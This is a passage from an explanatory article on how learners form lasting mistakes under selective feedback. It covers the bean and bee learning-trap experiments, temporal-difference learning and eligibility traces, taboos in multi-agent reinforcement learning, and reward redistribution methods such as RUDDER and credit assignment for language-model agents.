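where E is the network's energy, from 0 to 1, and B sets its appetite for risk. If the expression in the outer brackets was negative, the bonus was zero. With the neutral setting, B = 0, the bonus disappears at full energy. With the cautious setting, B = −0.6, it disappears once energy exceeds 0.625. With the risky setting, B = 0.6, it is still 0.08 at full energy and 0.33 at half energy.

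The neutral network again recognised only 12.6 good beans, so occasionally eating a bean it classified as bad did not correct its mistakes. The forager in the first section recovered after a single sound mushroom because its learning rate was 0.5. The network's learning rate was 0.02, so one outcome changed little. The network also learned about whole groups of similar beans together, which Eiser and colleagues believe made its mistakes harder to correct.

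The risky network had no gap and classified every bean correctly under selective feedback. But that score covers only ten of nineteen runs. The other nine reached zero energy before they had learned which beans to avoid, and the researchers replaced each with a new run until ten had survived. Under full feedback, four runs of the risky network also reached zero energy.

| Network | What it learned from | Good beans correct, of 18 | Bad beans correct, of 18 | Runs that died |
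|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All beans | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| First | Eaten beans | 12.6 | 17.5 | 0 |
| First | Eaten beans, and refusals as weak evidence of badness | 13.1 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Second, cautious | Eaten beans | 12.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Second, neutral | Eaten beans | 12.6 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Second, neutral | Eaten beans, and refusals as weak evidence of badness | 13.8 | 18.0 | 12 |
| Second, risky | Eaten beans | 18.0 | 18.0 | 9 |
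| Second, risky | Eaten beans, and refusals as weak evidence of badness | 18.0 | 17.4 | 23 |

The simulations show that selective feedback alone can produce a learning gap, but it may not account for the whole gap in people. Under selective feedback, the network became less accurate on good beans and no more accurate on bad ones, so its overall accuracy fell sharply, whereas people's barely changed.

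### Why unfamiliar beans seem bad

The players in Experiment 1 called about 62% of the unfamiliar beans bad, although half of the beans in the game were good. When an unfamiliar bean was equally close on the grid to a good bean and a bad one, they called it bad 61% of the time. Even when its nearest neighbour was good, they called it bad slightly more than half the time.

The learning gap partly explains the tendency to judge unfamiliar beans as bad. If a player wrongly believes that a good bean is bad, similar beans will seem bad too. The first network behaved this way. Its average output for unfamiliar beans was 0.42 under selective feedback and 0.53 under full feedback, where 0.5 is neutral. After the researchers allowed for the size of the learning gap, they found no reliable negative tendency left in the network.

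People in Experiment 2 still showed some bias toward judging unfamiliar beans negatively under full feedback, even though they had learned the familiar good and bad beans equally well. A general habit of answering "bad" when unsure does not easily explain this. If they had guessed "bad" as often for familiar beans they had not learned as they did for unfamiliar ones, their accuracy under full feedback would have been about eight percentage points higher for familiar bad beans than for familiar good ones. Fazio and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad bean than to its resemblance to a good one.

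That weight depends on what is at stake. Shook, Fazio and Eiser (2007), in *Attitude generalization*, repeated the game with 160 students and six patches of beans, two worth +10, two worth −10, one worth +2 and one worth −2. As usual, players learned the bad beans better, classifying 68% of them correctly compared with 55% of the good beans. The researchers then scored the judgements of unfamiliar beans on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. A score of zero meant that players' judgement of a bean fell midway between their judgements of the nearest good patch and the nearest bad patch.

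| Nearest patch | Competing patch | Average score of the unfamiliar beans |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 | −0.23 |
| +10 | −10 | +0.07 |
| −10 | +2 | −0.23 |
| +10 | −2 | +0.21 |
| −2 | +10 | −0.12 |
| +2 | −10 | +0.02 |

When both patches had large effects, resemblance to the bad one mattered more than resemblance to the good one. This difference disappeared when the unfamiliar beans were close to a patch with a large effect and the competing patch had a small one. Beans close to a patch with a small effect did not reliably take on its value.

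The students only had to say whether a bean was good or bad, but they seem to have considered how good or bad it might be. This would be sensible if they were deciding whether to eat it, since a bean equally likely to be worth +10 or −2 is worth +4 on average. But a bean equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 is worth zero on average, so average payoffs do not explain why people leaned towards "bad" when the stakes were equal.

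Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Positive Versus Negative Valence*, review a series of studies in which some people gave more weight to resemblance to good beans and others to resemblance to bad ones. They report that this difference predicts how people judge other new situations, including how sensitive they are to rejection and how readily they take risks. The average tendency to give more weight to bad items is therefore not a fixed feature of human learning. Fazio is an author of all the bean studies described here, so they are not independent replications.

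### What a learner records about a refused item

The simplest assumption is that a learner learns nothing from an item it refuses. The forager's update rule and the network that learned only from eaten beans both work this way. But the rat that keeps running from a tone may be learning something from each escape, and Eiser and colleagues tried to model this in their network. Whenever the network refused a bean, the program adjusted the connections as if the bean had been bad, but with a tenth of the usual strength.

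In the first network, this reduced the average error for bad beans from 0.25 to 0.09, because its outputs for them kept falling after it had started to refuse them. The number of good beans it recognised hardly changed, at 13.1 compared with 12.6. It had already been refusing the other good beans, but now its incorrect outputs for them also became more extreme.

We can see why this matters by returning to the forager that wrongly refuses brown mushrooms. Its estimate is −1 and its learning rate is 0.5. Suppose each refusal counts as a meal worth −4, but with a learning rate of only 0.05. After n refusals its estimate is

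V = −4 + 3 × 0.95ⁿ.

A forager that records nothing when it refuses a mushroom needs to eat only one good one to start eating again. A forager that treats each refusal as evidence estimates a mushroom's value at about −3.03 after 22 refusals. Eating one good mushroom raises this estimate only to −0.02, so it still refuses the next one. It therefore has to explore more often, or more persistently, to correct the same mistake.

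Filling in missing outcomes can also help. If the forager knows that brown mushrooms in this region are worth +2 on average, it could record that value for each one it refuses. With the same weak learning rate, its estimate would rise above zero after eight refusals, and it would start eating brown mushrooms again without tasting another first. But if it also recorded +2 for each red mushroom it refused, it would go back to eating poisonous ones.

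A third possibility is that the forager fills in missing outcomes with whatever it already expects. The prediction error is then zero and the estimate does not move, but the forager may become too confident in it. Suppose the estimate is the average of all the outcomes in the forager's memory. After four real meals, the next one would move the estimate by one fifth of the prediction error. If the forager has also stored 15 imagined outcomes, the next real meal moves the estimate by only one twentieth of the error.

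People's memories seem to change even when they don't see the outcomes of their choices. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, asked people to choose repeatedly between items they had learned to associate with rewards, without showing them any results. The choices alone changed these associations in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and biased later decisions. Since people were choosing between rewarded items, we can't learn from this experiment what someone stores after simply refusing an item.

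*Constructivist Coding*, by Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, reported that people reconstruct experience, which may be another way of filling in outcomes. It also found that selective feedback did not impair performance. In the bean experiments, selective feedback changed which beans people got wrong without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. A single score for overall performance can miss such a change, so the two findings may not conflict.

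Filling in missing outcomes could also explain why the bean players did relatively well on bad beans. In the last round of Experiment 3, players ate 68% of the good beans and 43% of the bad ones, so a player who assumed that every refused bean was bad would have been right about 64% of the time. That assumption would improve the player's memory of bad beans but reinforce mistakes about good ones.

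The bean experiments did not test this explanation. An experimenter could test it by choosing beans at random and preventing the player from eating them, without revealing their effects. If players store nothing about these beans, they should later judge them like unfamiliar beans of similar appearance, but if they fill in the effects they expected, they should be more confident about these beans than about unfamiliar ones. This test would not show whether choosing to refuse a bean has an additional effect, as it does in the simulation that treats each refusal as evidence.

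## How one bad experience can rule out a whole category

The bean players had to tell apart 36 similar beans, and they made lasting mistakes even though each bean always had the same effect. People also make lasting mistakes about items that look clearly different. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studies learning traps, which are false beliefs that survive long experience because they prevent the choices that would correct them. In the paper's task, an item is harmful only if it has two particular features together. A learner who blames just one of those features also refuses the safe items that have it without the other.

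### A rule that never leads to harm

The player is a beekeeper who sees what the bees in a hive look like and then decides whether to collect honey there. Suppose bees with two legs and a spotted body sting, and all other bees give honey. The player gains and loses nothing by leaving a hive alone.

| | Striped body | Spotted body |
|---|---|---|
| **Six legs** | Honey, +1 | Honey, +1 |
| **Two legs** | Honey, +1 | Sting, −3 |

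The player first collects honey from two kinds of six-legged bee, one striped and one spotted. A two-legged spotted bee then stings the player. The number of legs can explain these outcomes, but body pattern alone can't, because one spotted bee gave honey and another stung. The player therefore decides to avoid two-legged bees.

From then on, every bee the player approaches gives honey, as the rule predicts. The player could discover that the rule is wrong only by approaching a two-legged striped bee, but avoids them. In a round of 16 bees, four of each kind, the player earns 8 points. Avoiding only the two-legged spotted bees would earn 12, and approaching every bee would earn nothing.

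In the hot stove effect, a learner gives up an item that is good on average after bad luck with it. Even with no bad luck, the beekeeper may give up two-legged striped bees without ever trying one.

Exploring may not correct this mistake either. A player who has stopped looking at body patterns sees two-legged bees as a single group that gives +1 half the time and −3 the other half, an average of −1. Trying more of them at random only confirms that the group is worth avoiding. To correct the mistake, the player also has to notice that all the honey came from striped bees.

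### How many people find the full rule

In an earlier version of the task, Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed 101 people bees that varied in four features, two of which mattered. Each person saw each of the 16 different bees four times. Honey earned two cents and a sting cost ten. One group had selective feedback and the other had full feedback.

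In a final test without feedback, people chose correctly 71.5% of the time after selective feedback and 81.5% after full feedback. Someone who perfectly followed a one-feature rule would be correct 75% of the time. To check whether the selective group was following such a rule or just choosing less consistently, Rich and Gureckis compared each person's choices with the one-feature rule that fitted them better. Choices matched that rule 83% of the time after selective feedback and 74% after full feedback. Someone who perfectly followed the full rule would match it 75% of the time. The selective group's mistakes were therefore largely systematic.

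Rich and Gureckis also asked participants which features had been useful. The right two were named by 22.9% of people after selective feedback and 40.4% after full feedback. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The selective-feedback group estimated that 35.8% of the hives were dangerous, and the full-feedback group estimated 28.2%. The true figure was 25%.

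*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than 25% of people with selective feedback learned the full rule in the 2018 study, while most people with full feedback did. Results varied in later experiments. The table below includes *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) and *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025). In all three studies, a person counts as following a rule if about 15 of every 16 choices fit it.

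| Experiment | Feedback | Full rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, second experiment, no advance information | Selective | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Hayes and colleagues, first experiment | Selective | 34% | 32% | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, random order | Selective | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues, random order | Full | 72% | 5% | 23% |

Li and colleagues used bees with four features, while the other two studies used three, which may explain why more people found the full rule in those two. Many people followed neither rule, so the trap is only one way to fail at this task. Full feedback made the one-feature rule rare, but more than a quarter of people still did not find the full rule.

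### Frequent losses and early examples

Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that bees with the special combination of features gave +3 points and all other bees gave −1. With these payoffs and selective feedback, 52% of people in the first experiment found the full rule. In the second experiment, only 27% did, compared with about 23% of those who met mostly friendly bees. Both figures include people who had advance information about how common friendly and dangerous bees were, but this information made no reliable difference on the final test.

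The reversal had a much larger effect on the one-feature rule. In the second experiment, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about 16 times higher when losses were frequent, which implies that only around 3% of people who had frequent losses ended with a one-feature rule. Frequent losses were therefore more reliable at preventing one-feature rules than at teaching people the full rule.

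Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay more attention to the bees' features. But the reversal also changes which bees people approach under the one-feature rule. A player who approaches every two-legged bee now wins three points from each spotted one and loses one point from each striped one. The rule still earns 8 points per round, but half of the player's approaches end in a loss. The mistake is now a false positive instead of a false negative, so players can discover it even though they see outcomes only for the bees they approach. The experiment does not separate this explanation from greater attention.

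Early examples can also lead people to rule out a whole category. Liu and colleagues controlled the first 24 bees that people saw. In one sequence, people repeatedly saw six-legged bees of both patterns and then stinging bees, which were two-legged and spotted. (The features differed from person to person, but the structure was the same.) The first safe two-legged bee appeared nineteenth, after six stinging ones. With selective feedback, 43% of this group ended with a one-feature rule, twice the share in the random-order group, and they tended to base it on the feature that the sequence emphasized, which in this example was the number of legs. With full feedback, only 8% ended with a one-feature rule.

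In a second sequence, people saw all three safe kinds before the first stinging bee. The results were not reliably better than with a random order, although this sequence should have protected people from the trap. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with abstract shapes, the protective sequence made the one-feature rule less common but did not help more people find the full rule. A further version with more stinging bees early on didn't help either.

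### Watching someone else choose

Hayes and colleagues tested whether seeing another player's choices, but not the results, would help people escape the trap. Participants played four rounds alone, watched a simulated player decide on 32 bees, and then played four more rounds. They knew that the simulated player had as much practice as they did, but that its choices might not be helpful.

Nearly 40% of people who fell into the trap and then watched someone use the full rule were using it themselves by the end. Of those who instead watched someone use the same one-feature rule they already used, 93% kept it. People who already knew the full rule ignored a player who used a worse one.

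In a second experiment, trapped people who relied on one feature watched a player who relied on the other. For example, someone who avoided two-legged bees would watch a player who avoided spotted bees. Copying that player would only replace one mistake with another, yet about 30% of the trapped people found the full rule. Seeing the player approach two-legged striped bees gave them a reason to try those bees. They already knew that six-legged spotted bees were safe, so they had no reason to copy the player's avoidance of them.

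Participants might have tried the refused bees only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Hayes and colleagues consider this unlikely because people who knew the full rule did not follow the simulated player. But those people had already collected honey from the bees that the player refused, whereas trapped people had no evidence against the player's choices. A person who tries a two-legged striped bee gets honey from it, whatever their reason for trying it.

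How people see the other player's choices may matter too. Hayes and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which people saw a partner's decision on each item right after making their own. The benefit was considerably smaller, perhaps because a long run of choices makes the other player's rule easier to recognise.

### Children explore more and earn less

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) turned the bee task into a game with wooden blocks. The blocks had black or white spots or stripes, and one combination, such as white stripes, was bad. Players earned one sticker, or one star for adults, when they put a good block on a machine, and lost two when they put a bad one on it. They started with four stickers or stars and saw 16 blocks, four of each kind.

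In one of their studies, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults played under the same rules. Before seeing the results for the first four blocks, players also guessed whether each block was good.

| Age | Good blocks tried | Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | Average final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

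Children and adults made similar guesses, but children were much more willing to try a block they expected to be bad. They were also more likely to identify all four kinds correctly afterwards. Once Liquin and Gopnik controlled for how many blocks each person tried, age no longer predicted who learned the full rule.

Children may have learned which kinds of block were good without learning a general rule. When Liquin and Gopnik showed children blocks with the same patterns on a new background colour, the children did not do reliably better than adults. There were only four kinds of block, so a child who had tried each one could remember the results.

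The game was also too short for children to benefit much from what they had learned, but a longer game might not have helped. In a later study, Liquin and Gopnik told four- and five-year-olds the full rule and gave them four more blocks. The children gained only 1.7 stickers on average, because they often tried the bad block anyway. A player who perfectly followed a one-feature rule would have gained two.

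This later study also tested whether children and adults draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Before anyone learned the rule, the experimenter chose which blocks went on the machine. Some people saw the results for all four kinds of block. Others didn't see one of the good kinds, which resembled the bad one, and the results for the three kinds they did see fit both a one-feature rule and the full rule.

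| Evidence | Age | Full rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds | 4–5 | 16% | 63% |
| Three kinds | Adults | 6% | 77% |
| All four kinds | 4–5 | 59% | 19% |
| All four kinds | Adults | 43% | 29% |

Both age groups usually chose a one-feature rule when the evidence allowed it, with no statistically reliable difference between them. This suggests that children avoided the trap mainly because they collected more evidence, not because they preferred more complicated rules.

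### Narrow attention or a preference for simple rules

Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention, in which people learn to look at features that have predicted outcomes and stop noticing the others. People may instead notice every feature but prefer the simplest rule that fits what they have seen. Someone who has stopped noticing stripes might dismiss honey from a two-legged striped bee as luck, while someone who only prefers simple rules should see that their rule is wrong.

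Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed that narrow attention can produce the trap in a computer model. The model judges each item by its similarity to remembered ones and learns how much weight to give each feature. When it received outcomes only for the items it accepted, it continued to refuse some safe items. It almost stopped doing so when the researchers held the weights constant. The trap also disappeared when the model received the same number of outcomes for randomly chosen items, so a general shortage of information did not cause it.

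However, people may not work like this model. Li and colleagues note that it falls into the trap less often than people do. They also describe three attempts in the 2018 study to stop people's attention from narrowing: hiding random features, giving each item distinctive markings and making outcomes less certain. None helped people find the full rule. This is only weak evidence against the attention explanation, because the changes may also have made the task harder.

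*Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same kind of model to the choices of 75 people, who later formed the random-order group with selective feedback in the 2025 paper. People whose estimated attention was narrower early on were more likely to end up in the trap. But these estimates come from the choices themselves, so a person who refuses two-legged striped bees is estimated to have narrow attention even if they saw the stripes and considered them irrelevant.

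Eye movements measure attention more directly. Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults* describes an experiment in which the relevant features changed without warning. Adults were more likely than four-year-olds to ignore a feature that had become important, and people who had looked more selectively were more likely to miss it. This supports the attention explanation, although the task was different and the researchers did not control where people looked.

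Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, also changed the rule partway through, this time in the bee task. For 21 people in the trap, the change affected only bees they were already refusing. None of them noticed it, and 19 kept their old rule. Paying closer attention would not have helped them, because none of the bees they approached had changed.

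Liquin and Gopnik's experiment with chosen evidence separates the two explanations better. Most adults who saw three kinds of block inferred a one-feature rule after six results, without having refused anything. A preference for simple rules easily explains this. But it doesn't explain why 29% of adults who saw all four kinds still chose a one-feature rule, since they had twice seen a result that contradicted it. Narrow attention or poor memory could explain that choice.

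People who prefer a simple rule can also still test it. In the block game, an adult who has refused a kind of block once will see it only three more times. Trying it can gain at most three stars and may lose two, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the block is good is above 40%. In Li and colleagues' bee game, each combination of the two relevant features appears 32 times. With 30 appearances left, a player can risk three points to gain 30, so trying the bee is worthwhile if the chance that it is good is above one in eleven. A reasonable preference for simple rules could therefore explain adults' caution with the blocks, but it explains less convincingly why players would refuse the same bees throughout a long game.

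## How a late consequence is credited to an earlier meal

In the experiments with beans and bees, people saw the outcome immediately after each choice. Many foods take longer to act. A forager that eats a poisonous berry in the morning may eat several other things before it falls ill, and must then work out which food made it ill. The forager can get this wrong even if the poison acts every time and it never mistakes one berry for another.

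### How the sight of food gains value

An agent can start learning before a reward arrives. In temporal-difference learning, it keeps a value estimate for each situation, which is its guess of the total reward still to come. It corrects this estimate as soon as the next situation turns out better or worse than expected. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward received during the step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The agent then moves V(now) by a fraction α of the error. If nothing follows a meal, V(next) is zero and this is the same rule that the forager used for mushrooms.

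Suppose a forager walks down a path, sees a berry, picks it and eats it, and eating it is worth +4. All its estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

| Trips completed | On the path | Berry in sight | Berry in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Many | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the first trip, the forager makes a prediction error only when it eats, and that error raises its estimate for a berry in the hand to 2. On the second trip, picking the berry takes the forager from a situation it values at 0 to one it values at 2, so the sight of the berry gains value before the forager eats anything that day. On the third trip, the path gains value in the same way. After many trips, eating the berry no longer causes any error, because the forager already expects the full reward when it reaches the path.

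Recordings from monkeys show a similar shift. Many dopamine neurons, which help the brain learn about rewards, at first fire when a monkey receives a drop of apple juice. After training, they fire instead when a light signals that juice is coming. If the juice does not come, their activity falls below its normal level at the moment the juice was due. This drop resembles the forager's prediction error, which would be −4 if the berry in its hand turned out to be worthless.

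On each trip, only a fraction α of the value moves back, and only by one situation. The first change to reach a situation n steps before the reward is αⁿ times the reward, which is tiny when n is large. These changes add up over repeated trips, and in this example the estimate passes half its final value after about n/α trips, or about 1,000 trips if the reward is 100 steps away and α is 0.1. But *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the delayed-reward problems it analyses, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay.

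Value also moves back correctly only through situations that the agent can tell apart. Suppose the forager eats a red berry, picks blue ones for an hour and then falls ill. If picking blue berries looks the same whether or not the forager has been poisoned, it lowers its estimate for blue berries before its estimate for red ones. Only healthy days spent picking blue berries can raise the blue estimate again.

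### A fading record of recent meals

An eligibility trace lets an outcome change the estimates for earlier events directly, without passing through every situation in between. The agent keeps a number, e, for each kind of food. At every step it multiplies all these numbers by a decay factor d, and whenever it eats a food it adds 1 to that food's number. When a prediction error δ arrives, the agent changes the estimate for each food by

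αδe.

In the standard algorithm, TD(λ), the decay factor is γ multiplied by a second setting, λ. If λ is 0, the algorithm updates only the estimated value of the latest event. If λ and γ are both 1, every event since the start of the episode is equally eligible for credit.

With a decay factor d of 0.9, an event 10 steps back keeps 35% of its original weight, but an event 50 steps back keeps only 0.5%. A slower decay preserves more of an old event's weight, but also more of the weight of everything the agent has done since. If one event happens at every step, an event k steps back has a share (1 − d)dᵏ of the total trace. This share is largest when d = k/(k + 1). For an event 100 steps back, the largest possible share is 0.37%.

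The agent then has to rely on repetition. Harmless events also happen on days without illness, so their estimates can recover, while the poisonous food causes illness every time. But an agent that refuses the foods it has blamed will not get this repetition.

### When the safe berry takes the blame

Suppose a forager eats a poisonous red berry at step 0 and safe blue berries at steps 1 and 2. At step 3 it falls ill, which gives a completely unexpected reward of −10. The decay factor is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.1, and we ignore any reward from the taste.

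| Berry | Eaten at | Trace at step 3 | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Step 0 | 0.8³ = 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Blue | Steps 1 and 2 | 0.8² + 0.8 = 1.44 | −1.44 |

Blue berries lose nearly three times as much value as the red berry because the forager ate more of them and ate them later. Changing the decay factor d would not fix this. The trace for blue is (1 + d)/d² times the trace for red, so it is at least twice as large even if the traces do not fade.

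If both estimates were +1 before the meal, the estimate is now −0.44 for blue and +0.49 for red. The forager stops eating blue berries but keeps eating red ones. The next time it eats a red berry, it falls ill three steps later and has eaten nothing else it could blame. The estimate for red falls by another 0.51 to −0.02, so the forager stops eating red berries too.

After two meals, the forager has identified the poisonous berry, but it will never learn that the other one is safe. Although no outcome was noisy, the delay led it to suspect the safe berry, and it can't correct this mistake because it now refuses to eat that berry.

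Dropping blue berries even helped the forager identify the poison, because it removed the other possible cause. Doctors use the same logic when they put a patient with a suspected food allergy on an elimination diet. But they then reintroduce the foods one at a time, and the forager skips this exploration.

### Taboos as early warnings

A forager would make fewer mistakes like this if eating the poisonous berry had an immediate unpleasant effect. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups in which other agents could provide that early signal. They developed the work further in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

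Eight agents at a time moved around a small grid with 24 kinds of berry. Each agent had its own neural network, which received only coloured pixels and learned by trial and error. Each berry earned an agent 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry earned it only 1 point. The poison carried no separate penalty, so its harm showed up only as smaller rewards from later berries.

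The agents could also punish each other with a beam, which normally cost the user 20 points and the target 35. In some groups, eating certain berries was taboo. An agent that broke a taboo changed colour in the view of the others, though not in its own, until another agent punished it. An agent that punished a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The researchers compared three conditions:

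| Condition | Taboo berries |
|---|---|
| No rules | None |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry |

Without rules, the agents never reduced the time they spent poisoned. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, they learned to avoid it, and the group eventually scored more than the groups without rules, even counting the points lost through punishment. A taboo berry still gave 4 points, but punishment took away 35, so eating one lost points on average if other agents punished more than about 11% of violations. The punishment could also come soon after the meal, before the agent had eaten many other berries.

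The simulation may exaggerate how hard it is for an agent to discover the poison on its own. The networks trained on sequences of 100 steps, and the poison took 100 steps to act, so a meal and the start of its effect never fell within the same sequence. Only a network's memory and its estimates of future reward could connect the two. An agent trained on longer sequences might have had a better chance of discovering the poison.

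Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped the groups further, but only for part of their training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each. The groups with two taboos earned reliably more than those with one in the fourth and fifth periods, after correction for the ten comparisons. Later in training, the two-taboo groups also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

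The proposed explanation is that agents got more practice at punishing when there were two taboos. To punish a marked agent, an agent has to recognise it, approach it and aim the beam. These skills are the same whichever berry the marked agent ate, whereas avoiding a taboo berry requires learning about that particular berry. With two taboos, agents broke the rules more often at first, so the others had more chances to punish them. Punishment then became quicker and more certain, so each agent could more easily learn which berries led to it.

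Several results support this account. Among the 15 groups with only the important rule, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 groups with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance. When trained agents were placed alone in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent, those from groups with both taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry. The second taboo therefore changed what individual agents had learned, though not necessarily through extra practice.

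In the 2020 paper, Köster and colleagues also varied the delay from 50 to 150 steps and the number of kinds of berry from 16 to 28. The harmless taboo tended to help more when the delay was longer or there were more kinds of berry, although the pattern was uneven. We would expect this if social punishment is most useful when agents have the most trouble learning from the poison itself.

The harmless taboo makes the agents refuse a good berry. This did little harm here, since berries were plentiful and there were 22 other safe kinds, but it would do much more if the group banned a staple food. Exploration would correct the forager's mistake about blue berries but not this refusal, because an agent that tries the harmless berry may actually lose 35 points.

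The researchers, not the agents, chose which berries were taboo, and they rewarded agents for punishing violations, so the rule already contained the knowledge that the agents could not acquire alone. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments on how people might turn such knowledge into a rule. The first people in a chain learned that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable, and each person taught the next. By the fourth generation, people concluded that the action was forbidden and deserved punishment, partly because teachers increasingly passed on commands, such as not to eat the purple berries, without explaining why.

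A rule given without a reason can protect people from a harm they do not understand, but without reasons, people struggle to tell useful rules from useless ones. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups that add ash when cooking maize and generally explain the practice only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. Someone who stopped adding ash would get ill too slowly to connect the illness with the change.

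### Dividing a final result among earlier steps

An eligibility trace assigns blame according to how recently and how often something happened. If an agent has records of many complete episodes, it can also use what usually follows each event. RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a neural network on such records to predict, at every step, the total reward that the episode will bring. The credit for a step is then the change it causes in this prediction:

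credit = prediction after the step − prediction before the step.

This method, called reward redistribution, replaces one late reward with smaller rewards along the way. Each credit is the change from one prediction to the next, so the credits add up to the final prediction minus the starting one. At the end of the episode, the method adds any difference between this sum and the actual reward, so the total reward stays the same and the same behaviour remains best.

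Suppose the forager eats three berries a day. The first is red one day in ten, and the others are always blue. Before the first berry, a well-trained network predicts −1, the average result of a day. If that berry is red, the prediction falls to −10, so the berry receives a credit of −9. The two blue berries leave the prediction at −10, so they receive no credit. The illness receives none either, because the network had already predicted it. The credits add up to −9, but the day's result is −10, so the method adds the missing −1 at the end of the day. It adds the same −1 on healthy days, so this correction doesn't favour either kind of berry.

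The method does not attribute the illness to the blue berries because the records include days when the forager ate them and stayed healthy. A forager with such records could rule out blue berries as the cause without eating another one, which an eligibility trace cannot do. But if its only record of blue berries is from the day it fell ill, it cannot learn what would have happened without the red berry by dividing that day's result differently. The same is true if it has always eaten red and blue berries together.

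The network may also learn to rely on late symptoms. If the forager always turns pale before it falls ill, the network can predict the illness from the pallor and ignore the berry, which then gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To discourage it, they represent each step in the network's input by its difference from the previous step, so that later steps do not simply repeat information about earlier ones.

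The researchers tested RUDDER on 52 Atari video games by adding it to a standard learning algorithm. The combination scored higher than the standard algorithm alone in 29 games and lower in 23, a small overall advantage. The gains were much larger in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where about 200 frames separate the first relevant action from the reward, the average score rose from 56 to 192. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER's network has trouble with extremely long sequences and can assign credit to steps that had no effect.

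Simpler methods can work if there are enough episodes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share of the final result. On a day with one red berry, each of the three berries would receive −3.33. If the forager eats one red berry and 29 blue ones over ten days, only two of the blue ones receive −3.33, so blue berries average −0.23, compared with −3.33 for red. The method undervalues blue berries on any single bad day, and it corrects this only if the forager keeps eating them.

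Researchers now use related methods for language-model agents, which often learn only at the end of a long task whether they succeeded. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) introduces SCALE, which predicts the probability of eventual success and credits actions for changes in that probability over several steps. The paper also shows that a network can predict overall results well but rank individual actions poorly, especially far from the end of the task. For example, a network might predict the forager's illness accurately from its pallor but be unable to tell which of two berries at breakfast is the better choice. SCALE therefore gives this credit less weight when its predictions are less reliable. It improved performance on five sets of agent tasks, but it assumes that early actions leave signs from which a network can predict success.

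A task can also provide its own early signs. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) adjusts the credit for each step based on the environment's immediate response and whether the agent is repeating a failed action. Like a taboo, this replaces some late evidence with early evidence, and it is useful only if the early signs agree with the final result. For example, it would give the wrong credit to a poisonous berry that tastes sweet.

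*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, a method that needs no separate network to predict success. It combines credit based on the outcome of the whole attempt, which is the same for every step, with credit based on comparing individual steps, which is more specific but noisier. GACA gives more weight to the step-level credit when the model was more uncertain about what to do, as measured by how low a probability it assigned to the words it produced.

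In tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, GACA had the highest average success rates of the methods compared. It relies on the assumption that the most important decisions are the ones the agent is most uncertain about. This is plausible if the agent hesitates over a choice that affects the outcome, but less so if it confidently makes a fatal mistake. For example, a forager that ate the red berry without hesitation and then deliberated over the blue ones would examine the wrong meal most closely.

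## How animals learn from illness that follows a meal

A rat can learn to avoid a food after one meal and one illness, even if hours pass between them, whereas RUDDER and similar methods compare many episodes to find out which step mattered. The psychologist John Garcia first described this effect, called conditioned taste aversion, in 1955. His rats drank sweetened water during a dose of radiation and then avoided sweetened water for weeks.

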